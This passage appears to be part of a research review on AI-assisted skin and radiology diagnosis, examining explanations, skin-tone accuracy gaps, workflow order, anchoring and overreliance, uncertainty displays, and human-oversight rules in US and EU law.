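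This answers the objection about heat maps, but the explanation could still persuade a physician to accept a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the classifier finds white lines and a grey pattern in a harmless mole and calls it melanoma. The explanation gives the system's reasons accurately, and the dermatologist can confirm that both features are there, but the diagnosis is wrong. An accurate explanation helps a physician catch the error only if she knows when the AI's reasons are insufficient. In the 2024 experiment, clinicians agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often, or more often, with such an explanation as without one.

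An explanation could also be useful without describing how the model works. If an LLM points out that a rash has no scale, a physician can check this and use it as evidence, whatever led the LLM to its diagnosis. The explanation's usefulness then depends on whether it includes evidence against the diagnosis as well as for it. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that LLM explanations often do not reflect how the model reached its decision, so the usefulness of even step-by-step reasoning may have to come from the evidence it gives users to check.

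In their preprint, Chanda and colleagues concede that restricting their AI to human reasons gives up some of its potential to recognise patterns that people do not see. They consider this worthwhile because physicians can verify familiar features. But a less restricted model might make fewer errors to begin with, so the restriction makes sense only if physicians do verify those features and catch errors as a result. Their own comparison showed no loss of accuracy, with a balanced accuracy of 81% for the explainable system and 80% for an ordinary classifier.

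The case for giving explanations to developers is stronger. A single heat map that highlights a ruler might be a coincidence, but hundreds of them would show that the classifier relies on rulers, and its developers could retrain it before any patient depended on it. Chanda and colleagues consider explanations that summarise a model's behaviour across a whole dataset well suited to quality assurance, but not to helping a physician with a particular lesion.

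## Does AI assistance narrow or widen accuracy gaps between skin tones?

AI assistance can widen the accuracy gap between skin tones even when the AI is equally accurate on light and dark skin, as it did for primary care physicians (PCPs) in the experiment by Groh and colleagues. Xu and colleagues report a smaller gap with AI assistance among both lay people and PCPs, but their data are too imprecise to show that the gap shrank.

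### Why diagnosis is less accurate on dark skin

Many skin diseases look different on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease classically forms a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, but Groh and colleagues note that it may look brown, black, purple or off-white on darker skin. A physician who has learned to look for a red ring may not recognise the rash in these other colours. Atopic dermatitis is red on lighter skin and purple on darker skin, where it also tends to cause more dryness, thickening and changes in pigment.

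Physicians and classifiers both learn mostly from pictures of light skin. Dark skin is scarce in dermatology textbooks and made up only 13.2% of the images with expert skin-tone labels that Xu and colleagues collected. In a survey Groh and colleagues ran with their experiment, 67% of PCPs and 33% of dermatologists said they had too little training in diagnosing skin disease in non-white patients.

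Lichen planus, an itchy rash, was the only one of the experiment's eight main diseases that dermatologists diagnosed more accurately on dark skin than on light skin, although the difference was not significant. Familiarity may be the reason, since the disease's classic sign, a violet hue, is more common on dark skin.

### How large is the gap without AI?

Groh and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care physicians, 116 dermatology residents (doctors training in the specialty) and 154 other physicians, from 39 countries. They used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. Eight of the diseases made up 78% of the images, and 32% of the images showed dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI). Physicians typed up to three diagnoses for each image.

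The main analysis includes only physicians who recognised an easy case of acne and diagnosed at least ten images, which left 296 dermatologists and 350 PCPs. Without AI, the dermatologists had a top-3 accuracy of 38% and the PCPs 19%. All four groups were less accurate on dark skin.

| Physicians | Top-1 gap | Top-3 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 5 points (p = 0.011) | 3 points (p = 0.117) |
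| Dermatology residents | 5 points (p = 0.114) | 5 points (p = 0.113) |
| PCPs | 3 points (p = 0.006) | 4 points (p = 0.008) |
| Other physicians | 5 points (p = 0.012) | 4 points (p = 0.092) |

Because PCPs were so seldom right, a gap of four points means that they diagnosed dark skin about a fifth less accurately than light skin. Gaps between skin tones were larger for some diseases. Dermatologists' top-1 accuracy was 20 points lower on dark skin for Lyme disease, 19 for pityriasis rosea, 18 for atopic dermatitis and 10 for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (CTCL).

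Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients had a seven-point gap in top-3 accuracy between skin tones. Years of practice made no significant difference. This fits evidence from other experiments that skill at the specific task matters more than time in the profession.

Both dermatologists and PCPs were also significantly less likely to say they would order a biopsy for CTCL, a cancer, when the patient had dark skin, which could delay diagnosis. But PCPs were 4.4 points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist, so they may have known they were less reliable on these images.

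### A fair AI that widened the gap

Groh and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one of two AI systems. One was a real classifier that was right on 47% of the images. The other was a simulated improvement, which the researchers made by replacing a random 65% of the classifier's errors with the correct diagnosis. It was right on 84% of the images. Both were about equally accurate on light and dark skin:

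| AI system | All images | Main diseases, light skin | Main diseases, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real classifier | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Simulated improvement | 84% | 84% | 82% |

Physicians entered their own diagnoses first. If their list did not include the AI's suggestion, they could make it their first choice, add it to the list or ignore it. They then learned the correct diagnosis before moving on to the next image.

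On the eight main diseases, the AI system with 47% accuracy raised dermatologists' top-1 accuracy from 27% to 36% and PCPs' from 13% to 22%. But it widened the accuracy gap between skin tones among PCPs by five points, both in top-1 accuracy (p = 0.008) and in top-4 accuracy (p = 0.048), which counts the AI's suggestion as a fourth diagnosis if the physician accepted it. PCPs' top-1 gap was three points without the AI, so it was about eight with it. The gap among dermatologists did not grow significantly.

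PCPs still became more accurate on dark skin. Their average gain of nine points, with a five-point difference between skin tones, implies gains of roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin. If PCPs used this AI, patients with dark skin would get more accurate diagnoses but fall further behind patients with light skin. Groh and colleagues leave open how to weigh gains in accuracy against fairness. Finding out why PCPs benefited less on dark skin seems better than withholding the AI, which would reduce the gap only by making diagnosis worse for everyone.

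In their summary of these results, Xu and colleagues agree that the 47% system widened the gap among PCPs, but add that the 84% system reduced it by about as much as their own AI did. The text of the 2024 article does not give the size of the gap with the 84% system or mention a reduction. Its abstract says that AI support widened the gap among generalists, without limiting this to one system. Matthew Groh co-wrote both papers, so the later summary may draw on results that the earlier text does not state.

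### How can equal accuracy lead to unequal results?

Users' final accuracy depends on how they respond to the AI's advice as well as on how good the advice is. If they respond the same way on both skin tones, a fair AI should narrow the gap. Suppose that users adopt the AI's answer in a share *r* of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. Their final accuracy is then (1 − *r*) times their own accuracy plus *r* times the AI's, so

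gap with AI = (1 − *r*) × (users' own gap) + *r* × (AI's gap).

When the AI has no gap, any amount of deference makes the users' gap smaller, and copying every answer removes it.

The gap can widen if users respond differently to AI advice on dark-skin images. In an invented example, users working alone are right on 60% of light-skin images and 55% of dark-skin images, a gap of five points. The AI is right 80% of the time on both. On light-skin images, users accept right advice 60% of the time (*a*) and switch to wrong advice 20% of the time (*s*), which raises their accuracy to 76.8%. The table shows three ways they might respond on dark-skin images.

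| Response on dark skin | *a* | *s* | Accuracy with AI on dark skin | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on light skin | 60% | 20% | 74.4% | 2.4 points |
| Accept right advice less often | 40% | 20% | 67.2% | 9.6 points |
| Follow wrong advice more often | 60% | 60% | 70.0% | 6.8 points |

The 47% system was slightly more accurate on dark skin for the main diseases, so its errors cannot explain why PCPs gained less on dark skin. Something like the second or third row must have happened.

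Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI made PCPs consider diagnoses they could not rule out, because they know less about what each disease looks like on dark skin. This might have added wrong diagnoses to their lists, but it probably explains little of the increase in the top-1 gap. Wrong suggestions lowered PCPs' top-1 accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Even if all of that loss came from dark-skin images, it would account for less than two points of the five-point increase.

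PCPs therefore probably accepted correct suggestions less often on dark skin. A PCP who expects a Lyme rash to be red might reject Lyme disease when the rash is brown, even if the AI suggests it. This would be underreliance, and warning PCPs to be more sceptical of the AI could make it worse. Comparing how often PCPs accepted correct and incorrect suggestions on each skin tone would test this explanation directly.

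Dermatologists seem to have been better than primary care physicians (PCPs) at telling good AI suggestions from bad ones. When all three of a physician's diagnoses and the AI's suggestion were wrong, dermatologists made the AI's suggestion their first choice 10% of the time and PCPs 14%. The preprint by Xu and colleagues does not include these figures.

The gains with the 47% system suggest that dermatologists put the AI's suggestion first about 27% of the time, and PCPs about 20%, when the AI was right and all three of the physician's own diagnoses were wrong. These estimates assume that physicians' unaided accuracy was the same whether the AI was right or wrong. By these estimates, dermatologists were nearly three times as likely to adopt a right suggestion as a wrong one, and PCPs about one and a half times as likely.

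### Training a classifier to be fair

Xu and colleagues tried to make the AI's advice fair with adversarial training, the method described earlier that sets the diagnosing network against a second one that guesses skin tone. The first network learns to make this quantity as small as possible:

diagnosis error − λ × (second network's error in guessing skin tone).

Here λ sets how much weight hiding skin tone gets relative to diagnosing well. The second network keeps learning to predict skin tone better, so the first can't succeed just because the second predicts poorly.

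The version they chose also takes the diagnosis into account. Suppose 95% of the melanomas in the training images are on light skin, compared with 70% of the nevi. Any feature that helps identify melanoma also gives a clue to skin tone, so a network forced to hide skin tone completely would have to discard useful medical information. The conditional version avoids this by comparing melanomas with melanomas and nevi with nevi.

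Adversarial training cut the mole classifier's gap from 9.1 points to 2.1 without reducing overall balanced accuracy, which was 84.5% with ordinary training and 85.0% with adversarial training. For the four main diseases in Study 2, it cut the gap from 14.4 points to 5.6.

The 2.1-point gap is probably imprecise. Only 556 of the 8,686 melanoma images came from datasets with expert skin-tone labels. If dark skin was as rare among these 556 as among all the labelled images, only about 70 showed melanoma on dark skin.

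A second measure also shows a somewhat larger gap. Given a randomly chosen melanoma and nevus, the classifier gives the melanoma the higher melanoma score 93.3% of the time on light skin and 89.8% of the time on dark skin.

### Did the gap really shrink in the main experiment?

The abstract of the published article, reproduced in Stanford's *All Publications*, and the preprint both report that assistance from a balanced AI reduced skin-tone disparities among lay people and PCPs. This table gives the preprint's estimates, with the PCP gap measured in top-1 accuracy.

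| Participants | Gap without AI (95% confidence interval) | Gap with AI (95% confidence interval) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.3 points (0.9 to 5.7) | 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.1) | 1.6 points (p = 0.356) |
| PCPs | 4.6 points (−0.4 to 9.5) | 2.9 points (−2.0 to 7.9) | 1.7 points (p = 0.641) |

The results do not establish that AI assistance narrowed the gap for lay people. Although the gap was significant without AI (p = 0.007) and not with it (p = 0.166), the two intervals overlap widely, and the second still includes the original 3.3 points. Showing that the gap shrank requires an interaction test, which checks whether accuracy rose more on dark skin than on light skin. The last column gives the results of this test, and neither is significant.

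The PCPs' gap was not significant even without AI (p = 0.069). The preprint's text reports a confidence interval of 1.3 to 7.8 points for this gap, which is inconsistent with that p-value because it excludes zero. The table above uses the interval from the preprint's statistical tables, which is consistent with the p-value.

The interaction test for lay people appears to contain another error. The preprint gives the coefficient as +0.6 points, which would mean that the gap grew, but the two gaps imply that it shrank by 1.6 points. The average gain of 6.1 points also fits a 1.6-point reduction, with gains of 6.9 points on dark skin and 5.3 on light skin. The intervals for the two gaps suggest a standard error of 1.7 points, and with that standard error, a 1.6-point reduction gives almost exactly the printed p-value of 0.356. The p-value is therefore probably right and the coefficient a misprint.

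With that standard error, the lay result is compatible with anything from a five-point reduction to an increase of nearly two points. The PCPs' interval is wider, from an 8.7-point reduction to a 5.3-point increase. It just includes the five-point increase that PCPs showed with the 47% system, so the two experiments do not clearly contradict each other.

A non-significant test does not show that the AI had no effect on the gap either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 1.6 points, the same analysis would need nearly 3,000 lay people in the Human-First workflow, and the experiment had about 310. A more efficient analysis might need fewer, because each participant judged the same images before and after seeing the AI's output, and the size of the standard error suggests that the statistical model did not make full use of these paired judgments.

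The evidence that the disparity among PCPs shrank with AI is stronger in relative terms. Their estimated gaps imply that without AI they correctly diagnosed about 9% of dark-skin images and 14% of light-skin ones, so their accuracy was a third lower on dark skin. With AI, they correctly diagnosed about 32% and 34%, so their accuracy was less than a tenth lower on dark skin. But most of this relative change came from the large overall gain in accuracy. If the gap had stayed at 4.6 points, accuracy with AI would still have been only about 13% lower on dark skin than on light skin.

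### Would the result carry over to real use?

The researchers selected images so that the AI also appeared fair to participants. This kept unequal AI errors from distorting the comparison between skin tones. No one selects the photographs that patients send in, so a deployed classifier would show any accuracy gap it has.

The formula for the gap gives an idea of how much this could matter. Lay users in Study 1 seem to have adopted the AI's answer in very roughly 30% of disagreements. Starting from their own gap of 3.3 points, and assuming they responded the same way on both skin tones, they would have ended up with these gaps:

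| AI's own gap | Expected gap with AI |
|---|---|
| 0 points (balanced by selection) | 2.3 points |
| 2.1 points (adversarial training) | 2.9 points |
| 9.1 points (ordinary training) | 5.0 points |

The observed gap of 1.7 points is close to the 2.3 points expected from a balanced AI, given how imprecise the data are. Partial deference to such an AI could therefore explain the smaller gap, even if lay people got no better at judging dark skin. The same deference that leads users to adopt the AI's errors would also have helped to even out their accuracy across skin tones.

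The table also suggests that adversarial training for fairness is worth doing, since an ordinary classifier might have widened the gap. But no participants received advice from an ordinary classifier, so the experiment cannot show that this training, rather than AI assistance in general, affected the gap.

Xu and colleagues argue that the AI's accuracy determines whether it narrows the gap, because a weaker AI leads physicians to adopt more wrong diagnoses on difficult images, such as those of dark skin. The 2024 experiment offers some indirect support. On the 236 images where its two systems made identical suggestions, PCPs changed their diagnoses 61% of the time with the 84%-accurate system and 54% with the 47%-accurate one, apparently because they had learned from feedback which system to trust more. Greater deference to a fair AI should narrow the gap.

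The two experiments differed in more than accuracy. Groh and colleagues told physicians the correct diagnosis after every image. They also gave no explanations with the AI's suggestions, while most of the PCPs in Study 2 saw one. The best test of the accuracy argument is the randomised comparison between the 47% and 84% systems, with the gap reported for each.

### Do LLM explanations affect the gap?

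Neither experiment shows whether LLM explanations narrowed the accuracy gap between skin tones more or less than the prediction alone, because the preprint combines the skin-tone results for all four forms of AI output. Separate results would be very imprecise. With about 78 lay people in the LLM condition, the confidence interval for the change in the gap would extend about seven points on either side of the estimate, and with 19 PCPs it would extend about 14.

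The fairness training applied only to the classifier. GPT-4V could still have described dark skin less accurately, even when the classifier's diagnosis was right. If it had learned mostly from descriptions of light skin, it might justify a correct diagnosis of Lyme disease by describing a red ring when the ring in the photograph is brown. A PCP who checked the explanation against the image might then reject the right diagnosis.

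Lay users, by contrast, might not be put off by a misplaced remark about redness, since the poor LLM explanations in Study 1 still seemed to persuade them when the AI was right. Such explanations could persuade them just as easily when the diagnosis was wrong, and they would probably find the error harder to notice if they had never seen the disease on dark skin.

Similar images could also be less useful for dark skin. Two of the three retrieved images matched the photograph's skin tone. The software had far fewer dark-skin images to choose from, so for dark-skin photographs these matches would often have been less similar.

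The dermatologists' ratings could be compared to see whether the explanations were worse for one skin tone than the other. An experiment could test whether such differences affect users by randomly assigning participants to read one of two explanations for the same photograph of dark skin, one that mentions redness and one that describes the colour actually visible. Including both right and wrong AI diagnoses would show whether the more accurate description helps users judge the AI's advice or only makes them more willing to follow it.

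## Does it matter who decides first, and which designs reduce overreliance?

Developers can change how much users rely on an AI without changing the AI, most simply by choosing when its answer appears. Users who see the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis seem to follow it somewhat more often. Experiments have not shown that this makes their final diagnoses less accurate overall, partly because the AIs tested were usually right.

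Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A physician who reads the AI's diagnosis of Lyme disease before she looks at a rash may search for a ring, find something like one and never consider eczema. In a Human-First workflow, she has to examine the rash and name a diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer.

A physician's own first answer can also become an anchor. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite research suggesting that people resist reversing a decision because they have put effort into it and favour evidence that supports it. People also tend to feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when doing so improved the result. A physician who has already typed "eczema" may therefore reject a correct suggestion of Lyme disease that she would have accepted if she had seen it first.

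### Order in the main experiment

Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the Human-First and AI-First workflows. Lay users' final accuracy was 0.5 percentage points higher with Human-First (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6, p = 0.650). For primary care physicians (PCPs), it was 2.0 points lower with Human-First (−9.1 to 5.0, p = 0.572).

AI-First users answered once with the AI's help, then gave their final answers after its output had disappeared from the screen. Between the two answers, accuracy rose by 0.2 points among lay people and 2.3 points among PCPs, and neither change was significant. Users probably kept most of their first answers. Anchoring would produce this result, but so would remembering advice that they had good reason to accept.

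The evidence for anchoring comes from the share of deferential participants, those whose final answers were right only when the AI was right. Among lay users, this share averaged 8.4 percentage points higher in the AI-First workflow. After statistical adjustment, the increase ranged from 7.4 to 9.9 points across the four forms of AI output, but none of these increases was statistically significant (p = 0.067 to 0.170).

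The evidence for the lay result is probably stronger than those p-values make it look, because each test used only one form of output, with about 78 people in each workflow. The increase was similar for all four forms, and combining the four tests would compare about 310 people with another 310. If about 42% of Human-First users were deferential, as estimated earlier, the 8.4-point difference would have a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. The deferential label includes many people who made their own mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong, but random assignment should have spread them evenly between the workflows.

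The evidence for PCPs is much weaker. When they read LLM explanations, the share who were deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher in the AI-First workflow. With about 19 PCPs per condition, that is a difference of three or four people. After adjustment, the difference was 12.1 points and not significant (p = 0.150). When PCPs saw only the prediction, order made almost no difference, but the effect of order did not differ significantly between explanations and predictions alone (p = 0.306).

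Chance could also have inflated the 19-point figure. In the Human-First workflow, PCPs who read LLM explanations had the smallest share of deferential participants among the four groups, which Xu and colleagues cite as a sign that expertise protects physicians. If that small group included a few unusually independent physicians by chance, PCPs would look more resistant to LLM text in that workflow than they are, and the increase in the other workflow would look larger than it is.

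According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, as reproduced by Stanford, has the more cautious wording that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the data better. Columbia DBMI nevertheless reports that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI's suggestion first.

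### Can people defer more without becoming less accurate?

Suppose that seeing the AI's answer first makes users adopt it in a larger share of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. If users' unaided accuracy is the same on AI-right and AI-wrong cases, then

change in accuracy = change in the share adopted × (AI's accuracy − user's unaided accuracy).

For lay users in Study 1, the similar final accuracy in the two workflows does not rule out anchoring, because anchoring could have little effect on overall accuracy. The AI's accuracy was 83.3% and the users' own was 69.7%. If users adopted the AI's answer in 10 more of every 100 disagreements, their accuracy would fall by 7.0 points on cases the AI got wrong and rise by 3.0 points on cases it got right. Because the AI was right in five of every six cases, their overall accuracy would rise by 1.4 points, a difference the experiment could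 easily have missed.

The formula is also a reason to be careful with any design that makes people rely less on AI. A design that reduces reliance on right and wrong advice equally improves accuracy only when the users are more accurate than the AI. Working alone, the PCPs in Study 2 were right on 11.5% of images, while their AI was right on 79.2%. If they had adopted its answer in 10 fewer of every 100 disagreements, their accuracy would have fallen by nearly seven percentage points.

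The order results for PCPs are unclear and show no gain in accuracy, although Xu and colleagues call their findings on order "clear evidence" for a Human-First workflow for clinicians. Better arguments for the workflow are that an AI may be much less accurate in a clinic than it was on the selected images, and that an error a physician accepts from the AI may do more harm than one the AI would have prevented. Recording the physician's first answer also lets a hospital measure how often the AI's advice improves or worsens that answer.

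### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato and colleagues tested both workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI showed a confidence score for every finding and put a red flag on those it scored at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing it.

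AI-First radiologists agreed with the AI on 91% of findings and Human-First radiologists on 89% (p = 0.04). The difference looks small because most findings were absent and everyone agreed about those. When the AI flagged a finding, AI-First radiologists reported it 71% of the time and Human-First radiologists 65%.

Most of this extra agreement concerned non-urgent findings. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of the flagged findings that needed immediate care, compared with 76% and 65% of the other flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. If so, experts may resist anchoring without being prompted when they know an error would be dangerous.

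As the formula predicts, the extra agreement raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, AI-First radiologists were 96% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 94% for Human-First radiologists. When the AI was wrong, AI-First radiologists were 62% accurate, compared with 66% for Human-First radiologists. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for AI-First radiologists, 90% for Human-First radiologists, and 94% for the AI alone.

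The Human-First radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers, and revised about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Ignoring a flag was often reasonable, since only 52% of the flags were correct. But the radiologists were also reluctant to withdraw findings that the AI had not flagged, even though the AI was far more reliable in those cases.

The study's figures indicate how many correct answers the radiologists lost this way. The 40 X-rays contained 91 findings, and the AI missed about 16. The eight radiologists together therefore had only about 130 chances to correctly report a finding that the AI had not flagged. They reported roughly 750 unflagged findings, so at least four in five of these were wrong, yet they withdrew only 18 after seeing the AI's output. Some of these errors are debatable because the correct answers came from a majority vote of other radiologists,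 who often disagreed.

People who commit to an answer first are not always this stubborn. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also answered first but accepted 64.3% of the LLM's correct answers when their own were wrong. The veterinary radiologists would have had to reopen a long checklist, and they received a score and a flag instead of reasons and sources.

Human-First radiologists were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated the AI as less useful. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not noticeably slow the radiologists down, but the experiment included so few of them that it could have missed a moderate difference.

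### AI-first and AI-second with a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. The physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In the AI-first group, physicians gave the model the case and could use its answer from the start. In the AI-second group, they first wrote their own answers using ordinary medical resources, then gave the model both the case and those answers.

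The model then wrote a synthesis of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of both. The AI-first group saw this synthesis only if they asked for it.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |

The three-point difference between the AI groups was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6, p = 0.22). On the part of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16, p = 0.026). This result was one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs replication, but it goes against the idea that doctors should always decide first.

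The model alone scored 87%, higher than physicians scored without it, so relying on it more would usually have improved their answers. The researchers did not plant errors in its advice or report separate results for cases where it was wrong. The trial therefore cannot show whether deciding first protects physicians from wrong advice.

After physicians in the AI-second group consulted the model, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. There is no comparable count for the AI-first group, because those physicians did not answer on their own first. Some may have abandoned a correct idea without writing it down.

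Cases took an average of 688 seconds in the AI-second group and 631 in the AI-first group, a difference of about a minute that was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six AI-second participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute might be worth the protection on a quick diagnosis, but the added time would be considerable over a full day of consultations.

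In the trial, the LLM seems to have anchored on the physician's diagnoses, which Xu and colleagues' classifier could not have done because it never received the user's answer. The LLM's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it had received both together. In a sample of 29 AI-second cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched AI-first cases, where the model had not received those diagnoses.

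A physician who gets such a list may take it as independent confirmation of her own diagnosis. Developers could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the result until she has committed to a diagnosis. Nobody in the trial used this workflow, which would combine independent judgements from the physician and the AI.

### Making users commit or wait

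A Human-First workflow is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Other forcing designs show the AI's advice only on request or after a delay. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that lay participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to answer first. Fogliato and colleagues also report that forcing designs have raised performance and reduced reliance on AI, but that people took longer to decide.

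Two similar experiments with lay people had less encouraging results. In Green and Chen's experiment, answering first improved performance only marginally. In an earlier experiment by Fogliato's team, it made no detectable difference to anchoring or performance. Forcing can reduce overreliance, but the benefit evidently depends on the task and on what people do with the extra time.

### Presenting evidence for and against

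An explanation that includes evidence against the AI's diagnosis gives users a reason to doubt it. The instructions given to GPT-4V in the main experiment did not allow for such evidence.

The synthesis that Everett and colleagues used is a version of this design, but their trial had no group that used the same model without it. They compare their results with an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and found little benefit from ordinary GPT-4. Physicians in the new trial gained 6.8 to 9.9 points. But only 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, and Everett and colleagues told everyone to paste the whole case into the model. Any of these differences, or the synthesis itself, could have contributed to the larger gain.

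Evidence that contrast helps clinicians resist wrong advice comes mainly from the two small experiments in the review by Ud Din and colleagues. The design is also risky because an LLM can nearly always produce an objection to a correct diagnosis, and many real melanomas lack at least one of the textbook signs. If the objections to right and wrong diagnoses sound equally convincing, users will reject more of both.

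### Showing similar cases before a verdict

Similar cases could help if users have to compare them with the image and draw their own conclusion. The software might show the most similar confirmed melanomas next to the most similar harmless moles, and reveal its diagnosis only after the user has chosen. A user who finds that the mole looks more like the harmless ones would have reason to question a prediction of melanoma.

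Xu and colleagues did not test this, because all their similar images had the label the AI predicted. When the AI was wrong, lay users' estimated loss of accuracy was slightly larger with these images than with the prediction alone, and not significantly smaller than with LLM explanations. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to expect one-sided examples to reduce overreliance.

### Displaying uncertainty

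Ideally, showing the AI's uncertainty would make people doubt its wrong answers but not its right ones. This requires the AI to be less certain when it is wrong, and users to respond sensibly to its uncertainty.

In a hypothetical example, an AI marks 30 of its diagnoses as uncertain, and 18 of them (60%) are right. A dermatologist who is right on 80% of such cases would get 24 right on her own, so she should rely on her own judgement. A lay person who is right on half of them would get only 15 and would do better by following the AI. But for the lay person, the useful response to the warning is to see a doctor, and an experiment that scores only diagnoses would not record that benefit.

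How the interface presents uncertainty also matters. The veterinary AI flagged only findings it scored above 60%, though its confidence in those just below was nearly the same. AI-First radiologists reported 48% of the findings scored between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those scored between 55% and 59%. Among Human-First radiologists, who rarely changed their answers after seeing the flags, the rate rose from 25% to 40%. That increase probably reflects differences between the findings themselves, so the flag probably explains only part of the larger increase among AI-First radiologists. Still, the flag seems to have influenced them even though the confidence score appeared beside it.

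Clinicians do not always respond to confidence scores. In the melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, they trusted high-confidence and low-confidence predictions equally. But in the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who saw cues about the reliability of an LLM's advice scored higher than those who did not. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, calls for trials that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and uncertainty. Such trials would separate the effects of these components, which most current interfaces combine.

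### Telling lay users about limitations

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether introducing people to an AI's weaknesses changes how they judge it. They recruited a representative sample of 418 people in the UK and showed each person 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which measured how closely the image resembled those the AI had learned from. The two scores could conflict, as when the AI gave a lesion 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability.

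The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five introductions. One gave no examples, and three gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth, the limitation disclosure, also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. Ventura and colleagues measured how far these ratings were from the AI's actual performance. Only the limitation disclosure reliably affected this distance, and only for ratings of individual cases, not of the system as a whole. Participants' trust did not become steadily better calibrated as they saw more cases. The set of cases they saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

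This suggests that a specific demonstration of failure can affect how people judge individual predictions. But participants made no diagnoses, so the experiment does not show whether they would have followed fewer wrong predictions. They also barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy in their ratings. Someone who rates a prediction as less trustworthy may still follow it if they have no better way to decide.

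### Which proposals have been tested?

Xu and colleagues argue that designs for lay users should put safety ahead of persuasiveness, while designs for clinicians should add to the expertise they already have. Their experiment tested few of the specific recommendations they make.

| Proposal | For whom | Evidence from the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Show the AI's uncertainty and fallibility on each case | Lay users | Users saw a confidence figure, but no group tested its effect |
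| Present suggestions as preliminary information for a professional to check | Lay users | Not tested |
| Prefer similar images to narrative explanations | Lay users | Tested only with one-sided images; no significant difference |
| Ask for a diagnosis before showing the AI's | Clinicians | Tested; no significant difference in accuracy or deference |
| Give a short rationale for routine cases, and more evidence when the clinician disagrees | Clinicians | Not tested |
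| Adapt the system to users who defer too readily | Both | Not tested |

The last proposal could include further rounds of explanation, or a second human opinion whenever the AI significantly changes a user's first assessment. It would be hard to apply because the system would have to identify users who defer too readily. Twelve images with two AI errors are not enough to identify them, and in ordinary use nobody knows at the time which of the AI's answers are wrong.

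A second opinion after every changed answer would catch some errors, but roughly three quarters of the reviews would be of changes that improved the answer. In Study 1, lay users who read LLM explanations gained about 1.3 right answers and lost about 0.4 over 12 images. Reviewing so many correct changes might be acceptable for a suspected melanoma, but less so for a mild rash.

Zewe reports another suggestion, that users give a hypothesis first and the AI then point out other conditions to consider. In the experiment's Human-First workflow, the AI instead gave a single diagnosis. The suggested design might make users less likely to treat the AI's answer as final. But radiologists who received a list of five diagnoses from GPT-4 often chose the first one even when it was wrong, so offering alternatives does not ensure that people weigh them.

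Orson Xu also told Columbia DBMI that a health AI should sometimes tell users not to rely heavily on its answer and should help patients prepare questions for their doctor. These ideas are untested too. They could reduce harm without improving lay people's diagnoses, so a fair test would record whether people with a dangerous condition sought care in time.

### What the law assumes about users

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from its definition of a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. The exclusion does not cover software for patients or software that analyses medical images, so neither AI in the main experiment would qualify. An LLM that advises physicians on written cases comes closer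 to qualifying.

The condition concerns what a professional is able to do, while experiments on automation bias measure what professionals actually do. A physician may not check the reasons she is given, or may check them and find them convincing even though the diagnosis is wrong. The explanation may also not reflect how the recommendation was made. GPT-4V wrote its explanations after a separate classifier had made the diagnosis, so a physician who reviewed them carefully would still not know why the classifier chose it.

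Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Once the rules for these systems apply, providers will have to design them so that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output (which the article calls automation bias), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it when necessary.

The experiments suggest that awareness is not enough. Physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had been trained to evaluate LLM output, but they still scored lower when the advice contained errors. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, telling lay people about the risks of LLMs did not make them more confident about when to rely on one.

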